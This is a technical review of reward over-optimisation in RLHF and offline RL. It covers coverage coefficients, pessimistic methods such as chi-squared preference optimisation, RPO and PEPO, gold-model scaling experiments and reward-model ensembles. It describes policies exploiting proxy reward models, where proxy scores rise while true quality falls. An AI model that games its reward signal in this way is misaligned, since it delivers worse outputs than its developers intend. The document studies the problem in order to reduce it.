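$$C_{\max}(\pi) = \max_{x,y}\ \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_D(y \mid x)}$$

If a policy gives everyone the treatment that doctors gave twice in 10,000 cases, its coefficient is 5,000. Dividing the size of the dataset by the coefficient gives 2, the number of cases that provide evidence about the policy. If the doctors never gave the treatment, the coefficient is infinite.

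Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, use an average ratio instead of the largest one. They assume that the reference policy wrote the outputs in the dataset, and define

$$C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

averaged over prompts. This equals 1 for the reference policy itself and grows as the new policy favours outputs that the reference policy seldom writes.

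The probability ratios between the learned policy and the behaviour policy multiply across the tokens of a structured output. If the learned policy makes each of 100 tokens 10% more probable, the whole reply becomes $1.1^{100} \approx 13{,}800$ times more probable. To keep that ratio below 3, the increase per token can be at most about 1%.

On a branching tree with $b$ options at each of $H$ steps, the probabilities of the $b^H$ complete paths add up to one under any behaviour policy, so at least one path has a probability of $1/b^H$ or less. The policy that always takes that path has a coefficient of at least $b^H$. With ten options and six steps, this is at least a million.

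A model that shares information between outputs needs less coverage from the data. Jiang and Xie describe refined coefficients that compare errors instead of probabilities. These measure how large the model's error on the new policy's outputs can be relative to its error on the data, given the kinds of error the model can make. If the data for the simulated body with 38 joints and 30 settings per joint come from uniformly random settings, the probability ratio for one particular combination is about $10^{56}$. If the true and fitted rewards are both sums of one score per joint, the refined coefficient is only $1 + 38 \times 29 = 1{,}103$.

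That improvement holds only if the additive form is right. In the two-drug example, the dataset never contained the combination, so its probability ratio is infinite. Under an additive model, the refined coefficient is only 9 if the three recorded options are equally common, because the score for both drugs can be calculated from the other three scores. The drugs interact, so the additive prediction of 6 is wrong by 11 points and a guarantee that assumes additivity does not apply, even though the low coefficient makes the combination look well covered.

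### The lower-confidence-bound rule

Jiang and Xie explain pessimism with a *bandit*, a problem with one state and several actions, called arms, each of which gives a random reward. In their three-arm example, arm 1 is the best, but arm 2 has the highest estimate even though its true average reward is low. A learner that chooses the highest estimate takes arm 2. A pessimistic learner works out a range of plausible values for each arm and chooses the arm whose range has the highest lower end. In this example it takes arm 3, which is worse than arm 1 by no more than the uncertainty about arm 1.

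For example, suppose a common treatment succeeds in 60% of cases and the dataset has 400 records of it. A hundred rare treatments each succeed in 30% of cases and have three records each. There is about a 93% chance that at least one rare treatment succeeded in all three of its recorded cases. If so, a learner that picks the treatment with the highest recorded success rate will choose a rare one.

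Standard confidence intervals that hold for all 101 treatments at once with 95% probability extend 0.10 either side of the estimate for the common treatment. For a rare treatment they extend 1.18, which is more than the whole range of possible success rates. If the common treatment's recorded success rate is 0.60, its lower bound is 0.50. A rare treatment's lower bound is at most −0.18, even if its recorded success rate is 1, so the pessimistic rule picks the common treatment.

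The proof of the general guarantee takes one line. Write $R(a)$ for the true mean reward of an arm, $R^-(a)$ for its lower confidence bound, $a^*$ for the best arm and $\hat a$ for the arm with the highest lower bound. Then

$$R(a^*) - R(\hat a) \;\le\; R(a^*) - R^-(\hat a) \;\le\; R(a^*) - R^-(a^*).$$

The first step holds because the lower bound of $\hat a$ is no higher than its true reward, and the second because $\hat a$ has the highest lower bound. The loss therefore depends only on how much we underestimate the best arm. We can also replace $a^*$ with any other arm, which is useful when the best arm has hardly any data.

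The number of badly sampled alternatives matters little, because the intervals widen only with the square root of that number's logarithm. With $1.35 \times 10^{56}$ rare treatments, as many as the simulated body has joint settings, the interval for the common treatment would extend only 0.41 to either side.

Jiang and Xie give corresponding theorems for policies that make many decisions. Let $J(\pi)$ be a policy's expected true reward, $\pi_c$ any policy we would like to match, and $n$ the size of the dataset. Leaving out factors for the range of rewards and the size of the model class, the learned policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies

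$$J(\pi_c) - J(\hat\pi) \lesssim \sqrt{\frac{\max_\pi C(\pi)}{n}} \ \text{ (plain)}, \qquad J(\pi_c) - J(\hat\pi) \lesssim \sqrt{\frac{C(\pi_c)}{n}} \ \text{ (pessimistic)}.$$

With 10,000 records and a comparison policy whose coefficient is 10, the pessimistic limit is 0.03. If some other available policy has a coefficient of a million, the plain limit is 10, which is uninformative when rewards lie between 0 and 1. Huang and colleagues add that the pessimistic guarantee also rules out a result much worse than the reference policy, because that policy's coefficient is 1.

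### Pessimistic reward fitting

Those are upper limits on loss, and an optimiser with a useless upper limit might still do well. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) prove that simply maximising the fitted reward can fail. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the output and that raters follow the Bradley-Terry model. They construct a bandit with four actions in which choosing the action with the highest fitted reward gives an average loss of at least 0.1 for every number of comparisons $n$ above one. In the same bandit, the loss of a pessimistic learner shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

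A simpler case shows how adding data can fail to reduce the loss. Suppose option B is worth 1 point and options A and C are worth nothing. The dataset has one comparison between B and C, and all the others are between A and B. Raters prefer C to B 27% of the time. If the rater prefers C in that one comparison, the fit places C above B by as much as the model allows, and the optimiser chooses C. The expected loss is therefore at least 0.27 points whether the dataset holds ten comparisons or ten million, because the extra ones are all between A and B.

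Zhu and colleagues' remedy keeps every set of feature weights that fits the comparisons nearly as well as the best one, and scores a policy by the worst of them. For linear rewards this has an explicit form:

$$\hat J(\pi) = \hat\theta^{\top}(\phi_\pi - v) \;-\; f \cdot \big\|(\Sigma_D + \lambda I)^{-1/2}(\phi_\pi - v)\big\|$$

Here $\hat\theta$ is the vector of fitted weights and $\phi_\pi$ is the average feature vector of the policy's outputs. The matrix $\Sigma_D$ records how the compared outputs differed, $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps it invertible, and $f$ sets the width of the confidence set. The first term is the usual estimate, and the second is a penalty that grows when the policy relies on features that rarely differed between the compared outputs.

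The penalty includes the vector $v$ because comparisons give information only about differences between outputs' features. If two outputs have features $(1,1)$ and $(1,0)$, comparing them gives no information about the first weight, and with $v = 0$ the penalty can grow without limit as $\lambda$ shrinks. Setting $v = (1,0)$ subtracts that vector from both outputs' features, which leaves their ranking unchanged and limits the penalty's norm to at most 1. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as $v$.

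Their theorem treats the features as fixed, as if developers trained only the last layer of a reward model. For a full neural network, the worst-case search may be impossible to run as written. The substitutes they mention include InstructGPT's penalty for moving away from the original model, and they say their analysis gives a theoretical reason for that penalty.

### Why a KL penalty is weak pessimism

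Huang and colleagues argue that a KL penalty is too weak to fill this role. To see why, we need a measure of how much a reward model's error can grow when the policy moves. Let $e(y)$ be the error on output $y$. Rewriting an average over the new policy as a weighted average over the reference policy, and applying the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, gives

$$\Big|\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[e]\Big| = \left|\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\,e\right]\right| \;\le\; \sqrt{C(\pi)}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[e^2]}.$$

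The last factor is the model's root-mean-square error on outputs like those in its training data. The coefficient $C(\pi)$ is one plus the *chi-squared divergence*, the average of $(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} - 1)^2$ under the reference policy. Tang, Chen and He (2026) derive this bound for RLHF in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* and call the square root of the coefficient an amplification factor.

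Now move a probability of 0.1 onto an output that the reference policy writes one time in a million, and scale the other probabilities down to match. The KL divergence is

$$0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{10^{-6}} + 0.9 \ln 0.9 \approx 1.15 - 0.09 = 1.06 \text{ nats},$$

whereas the chi-squared divergence is about $0.1^2/10^{-6} = 10{,}000$. (Huang and colleagues put a factor of one half in their definition, which makes it 5,000.) The KL divergence contains only the logarithm of the ratio of 100,000, and the chi-squared divergence contains the ratio itself.

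If the reward model overrates that output by 5 points and is exact everywhere else, its root-mean-square error under the reference policy is only 0.005, and an ordinary test set would almost certainly not reveal the problem. But the new policy's predicted reward is too high by 0.5. The bound is $\sqrt{10{,}001} \times 0.005$, which is also 0.5, so it cannot be improved in this case.

Best-of-7 has nearly the same KL divergence, 1.09 nats, but it makes no output more than seven times as probable as before. With continuous scores, best-of-$N$ has a coverage coefficient of $N^2/(2N-1)$, or 3.8 for $N = 7$. The same reward model could overstate the reward of best-of-7 by at most 0.01. Two policies with nearly the same KL divergence can therefore differ fifty-fold in how much the reward model could overstate their reward.

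Best-of-$N$ is not safe at large $N$, though, because its coefficient grows to roughly $N/2$ and the possible error grows with $\sqrt{N}$. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that this growth can occur. In its example, one output has a reference probability of at least $3/N$, so $N$ draws include it more than 95% of the time. If the reward model's error is $\varepsilon$, best-of-$N$ then falls short of a comparison policy by more than $0.95\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2/32}$. For $\varepsilon = 0.05$, this bound is 0.08 at $N = 100$ and 0.84 at $N = 10{,}000$.

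The two penalties also lead to very different optimal policies. Under a KL penalty, the best policy can multiply an output's probability by as much as $e^{R/\beta}$, where $R$ is the range of the rewards. Huang and colleagues combine chi-squared and KL penalties, which limits the multiplier to about $1 + R/\beta$. With a range of 2 points and $\beta = 0.1$, the limits are about 485 million and 21.

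In the two-drug example, the additive model predicts 6 for a combination worth −5. We can rerun the example with a pure chi-squared penalty, as Huang and colleagues define it.

| Penalty $\beta$ | Both drugs (KL) | True reward (KL) | Both drugs (chi-squared) | True reward (chi-squared) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 2.28 | 2% | 2.50 |
| 1 | 23% | 1.11 | 4% | 2.64 |
| 0.5 | 86% | −3.87 | 7% | 2.41 |
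| 0.1 | 100% | −5.00 | 31% | 0.52 |

It is fairer to compare the best results each penalty can reach, because the same $\beta$ has different effects under the two penalties. No value of $\beta$ lifts the true reward above 2.29 with the KL penalty, while the chi-squared penalty reaches 2.76. With the chi-squared penalty, $\beta$ must still be chosen carefully, because at 0.03 or below that policy too prescribes both drugs to everyone.

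Huang and colleagues turn this idea into a training method, chi-squared preference optimisation, by changing one line of DPO. They replace DPO's $\log z$, where $z$ is the ratio of the new probability to the reference probability, with $z + \log z$. The added $z$ produces the chi-squared penalty. The logarithm is still needed because a pure chi-squared penalty can push probabilities to exactly zero, and DPO's formula for recovering a reward from a policy then no longer holds.

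They prove a guarantee that depends only on how well the data cover the comparison policy. It assumes Bradley-Terry raters, a model class that contains the ideal penalised policy, bounded implicit rewards and data generated by the reference policy. They also show that no method can have a guarantee of this kind if raters' preferences can be cyclic.

The bound has an encouraging form, but it is very large. It contains a factor of $e^{2R}$, which is about 22,000 for rewards between 0 and 5, so it would take hundreds of millions of comparisons to make the bound informative. Huang and colleagues attribute this factor to the Bradley-Terry model. Under that model, raters choose an output with a 5-point lead 99.3% of the time, so their choices barely distinguish that lead from a larger one.

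A penalty on the policy also does not reduce the error that arises when prompts in actual use differ from those in the labelled data. Tang and colleagues split the amplification factor into a part for outputs and a part for prompts. If one kind of prompt makes up 1% of the labelled data and 20% of actual use, the prompt part is about 2.2 even when the policy has not changed.

### Pessimism in practical training methods

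Liu, Lu and colleagues, in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, reach a simple training loss from a worst-case argument. They choose the policy that does best against an adversarial reward model, one that must fit the comparisons reasonably well but otherwise gives the policy as little reward as possible:

$$\max_\pi \min_r \Big\{ \mathcal{L}(r) + \eta\,\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big)\Big\}$$

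Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the Bradley-Terry loss, $\eta$ sets the strength of the pessimism, and $\pi_{\mathrm{base}}$ is a baseline policy, needed because comparisons reveal only differences in reward. Under certain conditions we may swap the maximum and the minimum. The best policy against a fixed reward model is then the familiar reweighted reference policy, and its penalised value is $\beta \log Z(x)$. After subtracting the baseline's reward and dropping constants, the whole expression becomes

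$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi) + \eta\beta\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{base}}}\big[-\log \pi(y \mid x)\big].$$

The second term is ordinary supervised training on the baseline's answers, and developers can use the preferred answers in the dataset as the baseline's answers. Liu and colleagues call the method regularised preference optimisation, or RPO.

The extra term corrects a weakness of DPO, whose loss depends only on the gap in log-probability between the chosen and rejected answers. If training lowers the log-probability of the chosen answer by 2 and of the rejected one by 5, the loss improves, and the freed probability goes to answers that no rater saw. Liu and colleagues observed that the probability of chosen answers fell substantially during DPO training, and much less with RPO. Changing $\beta$ in DPO only rescales the update from each pair, whereas the supervised term changes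 its direction.

RPO's guarantee requires that the true reward belongs to the model class and that the data cover the comparison policy relative to the baseline. It also requires the class to be convex, a disputed condition which roughly means that averaging two models in the class gives another model in the class. Fixed-size neural networks generally don't form a convex class. Huang and colleagues prove that, without convexity, DPO with a supervised term can lose the single-policy guarantee. The supervised term may still help in practice, but RPO's proof doesn't explain why it would help with a language model.

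Raters' mistakes and their preference for long answers can also distort the fitted reward. *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) extends RPO to handle both. Its method, DPO-COV, subtracts a penalty for each token from the reward that the policy optimises. It also gives every comparison an adjustable noise term, penalised at $\lambda$ per unit, which can account for a label that is unlikely under the model. This term caps each comparison's weight in training at $\lambda$. In plain DPO, a pair that the model ranks wrongly by 3 points has a weight of 0.95, whereas $\lambda = 0.7$ limits it to 0.7.

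The theorem for DPO-COV assumes a convex set of bounded reward functions that includes the true one, data that cover the best policy, and little total label noise. It also requires $\lambda \ge \sigma(R)$, where $R$ is the range of the rewards. With $\lambda$ that large, the paper's formula for the estimated noise always gives zero, because no allowed reward function can contradict a label strongly enough to make the estimate nonzero. The theorem therefore shows that the pessimistic method tolerates a little corruption, but it gives no evidence that the noise correction helps.

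Both RPO and the chi-squared method also require some knowledge of where the data came from. In the two-drug example, the chi-squared penalty worked because the reference policy rarely prescribed the combination. If the reference policy had chosen each of the four options equally often, a policy trained with the same penalty and $\beta = 1$ would have prescribed both drugs in 83% of cases, although the dataset still contained no such case. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, point out that mismatches between the reference policy and the source of the data are common. The answers in the widely used UltraFeedback dataset, for example, came from a pool of models that included GPT-4, whose output probabilities other developers can't obtain.

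PEPO infers uncertainty from disagreement between policies. It splits the comparisons into separate subsets and trains one DPO-style policy on each. After adjusting the policies' probabilities to a common scale, it gives each answer a probability proportional to the lowest of them. For example, if three policies give an answer 2%, 3% and 0.01%, PEPO uses the 0.01%.

Adding up these minimum values over all possible replies is infeasible, so PEPO draws a reply from one policy and accepts it with probability equal to the reply's minimum value divided by that policy's value for it. When the minimum values add up to 0.5, ten draws give at least a 99% chance of accepting a reply. When they add up to 0.01, a 99% chance takes about 460 draws, so the method is slowest on prompts where the policies disagree.

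PEPO needs neither the data distribution nor a well-covered baseline, but Barla and colleagues prove its guarantee only for a *tabular* setting, with a finite list of prompts and responses and a separate parameter for each. In that setting, nothing about one output's score can be inferred from another's, so policies trained on separate data share no source of error on an output that none of them saw. Language models do generalise between outputs, and models trained on separate data can make the same mistakes when they do. If every member of the ensemble used an additive reward for the two drugs, all of them would favour the combination, and their agreement could be mistaken for certainty.

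### How much pessimism is useful

All these methods avoid unfamiliar outputs, including some that would have been better than the ones they choose. In *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that existing methods give up too much for safety. They study offline learners that fit models of how the environment responds and then train on simulated experience. The usual pessimistic approach trains several such models and penalises actions on which their predictions differ. Lin and colleagues instead draw models at random, giving higher probability to those more consistent with the current value estimates, and maximise the average return over these draws. They report better results than leading methods on standard benchmarks.

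Lin and colleagues' method, PSPO, drops the penalty for uncertainty but still restrains the policy through a KL penalty towards a reference policy and a limit on how far each update can move the policy. The experiments therefore support replacing one form of restraint with another, not removing it altogether. Lin and colleagues also state that improvement from one round to the next is not guaranteed, because reweighting the models can cancel the gain from a policy update. The improvement they do prove is measured in the learned models, which may differ from the real environment. If the value estimates are too high, weighting models by their consistency with those estimates could favour models that share the error.

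The argument only partly applies to reward models, because the uncertainty is about the reward, not the transitions. We could average over all the reward functions that fit the comparisons, but where the comparisons don't determine the reward, the average depends on our prior assumptions. In the two-drug example, if we assume that positive and negative interactions are equally likely and equally large, the average prediction for the combination is 6, and the optimiser selects that combination.

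Whether to assume the worst therefore depends on how often untried outputs turn out well. Suppose the combination gives a reward of either 8 or −5, and a single drug always gives 3. The combination has the higher expected reward only if the chance of a good interaction exceeds 8/13, or about 62%. An arbitrary string of tokens has practically no chance of turning out well. For a small change to a familiar treatment or a well-tested reply, the chance could be much higher, and a rule that always assumes the worst would then miss real improvements.

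Jiang and Xie describe a less one-sided kind of caution, which limits *regret*, the gap between the chosen option and the best one. Suppose one arm is worth between 0.4 and 0.6 and another between 0.3 and 0.7. The lower-confidence-bound rule always takes the first and could lose 0.3, as could always taking the second. Choosing by coin flip cuts the largest expected loss to 0.15 and sometimes selects the more uncertain arm, which strict pessimism never does here.

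Chen and colleagues' experiments also suggest that the strength of the pessimistic term matters. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model in several ways and measured how often a judge preferred its answers to those of a GPT-4 model, with a correction for length. Plain DPO won 6.29% of the time, and DPO with only the pessimistic term won 5.50%. Full DPO-COV, which also includes noise and length corrections, won 7.61% with a pessimistic term one tenth as strong. These are single figures without error estimates, and the added corrections make it impossible to isolate the effect of weaker pessimism.

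In Chen and colleagues' theorem, if the total label noise stays fixed, the strength of the pessimistic term shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, apart from a logarithmic factor. Four times as many comparisons would therefore call for roughly half as much pessimism. Setting the overall level is harder. Huang and colleagues note that the best $\beta$ for their method depends on the coverage and true reward of the candidate policies, and that it is unclear how to choose it from the data.

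## Experiments with a larger model standing in for human judgement

To find the point where true reward peaks, an experimenter has to measure it many times while an optimiser works, and human judgements are too expensive for that. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human raters with a large reward model and treated its score, the *gold reward*, as the truth. Most later experiments on over-optimisation use some version of their design:

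1. A policy writes pairs of answers to a set of prompts, and the gold model marks the one it scores higher as preferred.
2. Smaller reward models, the proxies, train on these labels.
3. An optimiser improves the policy against a proxy, with no access to the gold model.
4. Both models score the resulting outputs at many levels of optimisation.

Gao and colleagues used a gold model with 6 billion parameters and proxies with 3 million to 3 billion. All were versions of OpenAI's language model GPT-3. The gold model labelled 100,000 comparisons, of which 10,000 were used only for testing. Gold rewards are in standard deviations, and the initial policy's average gold reward is zero.

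### The rise and fall of gold reward

In these experiments the gold reward first rose and then fell, while the proxy reward kept rising. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, two formulas fitted the gold reward well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the early rate of improvement and $\beta$ sets how fast over-optimisation reduces it (this $\beta$ is not the penalty coefficient of earlier sections). Both depend on the proxy and the optimisation method.

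As an illustration, take best-of-$N$ with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$. Its KL divergence is $\log N - (N-1)/N$, which gives these gains:

| $N$ | KL divergence (nats) | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 |
| 8,192 | 8.0 | 0.83 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 |

The best of 8,192 answers is then no better than the best of 10. The gain would return to zero at 16 nats, which takes about 24 million samples.

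Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$N$ formula after seeing results up to $N = 1{,}000$. They then ran the experiment up to $N = 60{,}000$, and the formula predicted the new results well. The reinforcement learning formula is less satisfactory near the start of training, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-$N$, both to reach its peak gold reward and to decline from it. As a function of proxy reward, gold reward followed a similar curve for the two methods, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. A developer who knows what KL divergence is safe for one method can therefore infer little about what is safe for another.

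Independent Gaussian error can flatten the rise in true reward but can't reverse it, so it doesn't explain the fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to text unlike the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in those data, a proxy may keep rewarding length well beyond the point where it helps.

Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$ for best-of-$N$, and the coefficients changed smoothly enough with size to predict the peak gold reward. Policy size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started with a higher gold reward, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Four passes over the same data were no better than one, but four times as much data helped substantially.

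The KL penalty was a weak remedy for over-optimisation. Its strength did not affect the gold reward at a given KL divergence. A stronger penalty only made training settle at a smaller divergence, which Gao and colleagues compare to stopping early. It also raised the proxy reward at a given divergence, widening the gap between proxy and gold reward. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. If it holds generally, a penalty protects a developer who already knows roughly the divergence at which gold reward peaks, which is hard to know without a gold model.

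Newer work applies the design to generative reward models, which write their verdicts as text. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) trained policies on the verdicts of judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Among judges that gave only an answer, larger ones produced better policies, even when the judge was bigger than the 4-billion-parameter policy. These judges usually sustained higher gold-rated quality than judges that reasoned first. Some judges from partway through training also worked better than the finished versions, so training a judge further does not always make it safer to optimise against.

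### The same shape without a separate reward model

DPO and similar methods train a policy directly on comparisons, so there is no separate reward model whose flaws an optimiser could exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) still found the same rise and fall. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC, which replace its loss with a squared error and a hinge loss respectively. They tried seven penalty strengths for each combination of model size and method, and measured how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summaries to the human-written ones in the dataset.

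As the KL divergence grew, the win rate typically rose and then fell. With weak penalties, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter models peaked within the first quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest models began to over-optimise almost at once, while the largest were more robust and showed little or no decline with IPO.

Rafailov and colleagues fitted the reinforcement learning formula to their win rates, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$, which is essentially the best-of-$N$ formula, fitted about equally well. The results are good evidence that win rates rise and then fall, but they only weakly support either formula.

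They explain the decline by how little the comparisons determine about the policy. Suppose there are three possible answers, and the dataset contains two comparisons between the first and second, with each preferred once. If the reference policy gives these two answers equal probability, DPO's loss is lowest whenever the new policy also gives them equal probability. A policy that gives each of them 50% therefore minimises the loss, but so does one that gives each 0.1% and puts 99.8% on the third answer, which no rater saw. In a small artificial problem with branching sequences and a single recorded preference, all three methods moved substantial probability onto sequences outside the data.

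Within each model size, how accurately the policy's implicit reward predicted held-out preferences had no clear relationship with the win rate, so checking that accuracy may not help a developer detect over-optimisation. Correcting for length didn't remove the hump in the win rate and may have made it worse.

This is a looser version of the gold-model design, because GPT-4 judges the outputs but people labelled the training data. A falling win rate could therefore partly reflect differences between GPT-4's preferences and the labellers'.

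### How the amount of feedback limits the gain

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons raised the gold reward, but they found no clean formula for the effect. Aouad and colleagues derived one from their model of independent Gaussian rewards, in which each response is a candidate answer to a given prompt with probability $p$. With $M$ comparisons, their limit of $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ on a policy's average gain $\Delta$ at a KL divergence of $K$ becomes

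$$\Delta \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The gain therefore grows at most in proportion to $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, apart from the effect of $p$. With $p = 1\%$, the comparisons limit the gain to $2.3\sigma$ when $M = 600$ and $4.2\sigma$ when $M = 300{,}000$, so 500 times as much data doesn't quite double the limit.

The proof treats the two limits separately. For the divergence, a standard inequality bounds how far an average can move when one distribution replaces another. Applied to Gaussian rewards, it gives

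$$\Delta \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2} \quad \text{for every } t > 0,$$

and the best choice, $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, turns the right-hand side into $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

The data contain $M$ comparisons, which involve at most $2M$ responses. The labels carry no information about any other response, so choosing one of the others gains nothing on average. On average, at most $2pM$ of the compared responses are candidates for the prompt. Even a policy that always chose the best of these would gain no more than the expected maximum of that many Gaussian draws, which gives the term with the logarithm.

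A policy can come close to these limits. Comparing every pair among about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses gives a complete ranking. For a new prompt, the policy draws up to $e^K$ of these responses at random and chooses the highest-ranked. Its KL divergence is at most $K$, and its gain approaches $\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K, \log(p\sqrt{2M})\}}$ when both terms in the minimum are large. If the labels are noisy, ranking responses by the share of comparisons they win works almost as well, and the loss from noise vanishes as $M$ grows.

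Aouad and colleagues say the upper and lower limits are within a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ of each other. This is right for a fixed $p$ as the dataset becomes very large, but the gap can be wider for realistic datasets. With $p = 1\%$ and $M = 300{,}000$, the limits are $4.2\sigma$ and $2.0\sigma$ when $K$ isn't the constraint.

They advise letting $K$ grow in line with $\log(pM)$. A smaller budget leaves some of the information in the comparisons unused, and a larger one risks over-optimisation. In the same example $\log(pM)$ is 8.0 nats, roughly the divergence of best-of-8,000, and ten times as many comparisons would add 2.3 nats. Because $p$ is unknown for real datasets, the advice gives a rate of growth but not a usable value of $K$.

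The theorem also supports only half of this advice. The proxy in the proof is the expected reward given the comparisons, and optimising harder against such a proxy never lowers the average true reward. The gain levels off beyond $\log(pM)$. It can fall only if the proxy makes worse errors than this ideal proxy does, as a trained network may.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The gold model labelled 300 pairs of answers for each of 1,000 prompts. The datasets ranged from two prompts (600 comparisons) to all 1,000 (300,000 comparisons). They then sampled 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold reward that each proxy reached at any level of optimisation. They did this for best-of-$N$ and for the KL-penalised policy, which they approximated by reweighting the sampled answers.

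For the reweighted policy, the table gives $R^2$, the share of variation in peak gold reward that each of four curves explained. In the rows with noisy labels, a third of the labels differed from the gold model's ranking.

| Proxy | Labels | $\sqrt{\log M}$ | $\log M$ | $\sqrt{M}$ | $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Exact | 0.991 | 0.988 | 0.795 | 0.564 |
| 0.6B | Noisy | 0.947 | 0.949 | 0.767 | 0.527 |
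| 1.7B | Noisy | 0.953 | 0.948 | 0.734 | 0.502 |
| 4B | Exact | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The data clearly rule out growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$, but they barely distinguish $\sqrt{\log M}$ from $\log M$. Statistical tests favoured $\sqrt{\log M}$ for the two larger proxies with exact labels but found no significant difference for the 0.6B proxy. With noisy labels, $\log M$ fits slightly better for the smallest proxy. The two curves are hard to tell apart because, between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, $\sqrt{\log M}$ departs from a straight line in $\log M$ by only about 4% of its range. The choice hardly matters for planning at this scale. Under $\log M$, going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons adds as much as going from 3,000 to 30,000, and under $\sqrt{\log M}$ it adds 11% less.

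The good fit is not strong evidence for the mechanism in the proof. In the theoretical model, comparisons carry information only about the responses they include, but the test prompts and their answers were all new. The proxies succeeded by generalising, which the theory represents only through the number $p$. Gold rewards within a prompt weren't exactly Gaussian either.

The practical lessons are also limited because Aouad and colleagues used the gold model to find each peak, which a developer can't do. They fitted the height of the peak, not the divergence at which it occurred, so the fits don't test the advice on $K$. They also enlarged the dataset only by adding prompts, so the experiment doesn't show how much it would help to collect more comparisons per prompt.

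### Ensembles of reward models

If several reward models make different mistakes, a policy that exploits one of them should score badly with another. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested this by training five proxy reward models on the same labels with different random seeds. They combined the scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

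For example, suppose all five proxies give answer A a score of 3, while four give answer B a score of 2 and one gives it 9. B has the higher mean, 3.4 to 3, but A has the higher minimum, 3 to 2. Subtracting half the variance from the mean leaves A at 3 and lowers B to about −0.5.

The gold model had 7 billion parameters, and the proxies had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion. In some runs, Coste and colleagues flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between raters. With best-of-$N$ up to 12,500 samples, neither cautious rule led to over-optimisation, but the plain mean did when the labels were noisy. Ensembles of 44-million-parameter proxies improved the final gold reward over a single proxy by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

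Under PPO, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but did not stop it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 stopped it with no notable loss of gold reward. With a single proxy, stopping over-optimisation in the runs with noisy labels required a coefficient of 0.2, and the final gold reward was much lower. A KL penalty may therefore be more useful as a supplement to a better reward estimate than as the only protection.

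Running five reward models takes a lot of compute, so some ensembles share most of the network between members. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) put three scoring layers on one 1.3-billion-parameter model. Under ordinary PPO, the score from a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model rose and then fell, and the version with three scoring layers largely avoided this decline. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes other ways to reduce compute, such as giving each member a small set of extra parameters or averaging the parameters of several models into one. However, members that share more of the network are more likely to make the same mistakes.

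Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) examined this problem with human preference data in *Helping or Herding?*. For each of three model sizes, they pretrained five models (the initial training on general text), changing only the random seed. They then trained five reward models from each pretrained model. The 25 reward models of each size had nearly the same accuracy on data similar to their training data, but two from different pretraining runs gave the highest score to different answers out of 16 more than half the time.

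Eisenstein and colleagues had to put the scores of such models on a common scale before combining them. Bradley-Terry scores contain an arbitrary constant that can differ between models, and these differences could otherwise affect a minimum or median across models. To limit this, they added a small penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each training pair towards zero.

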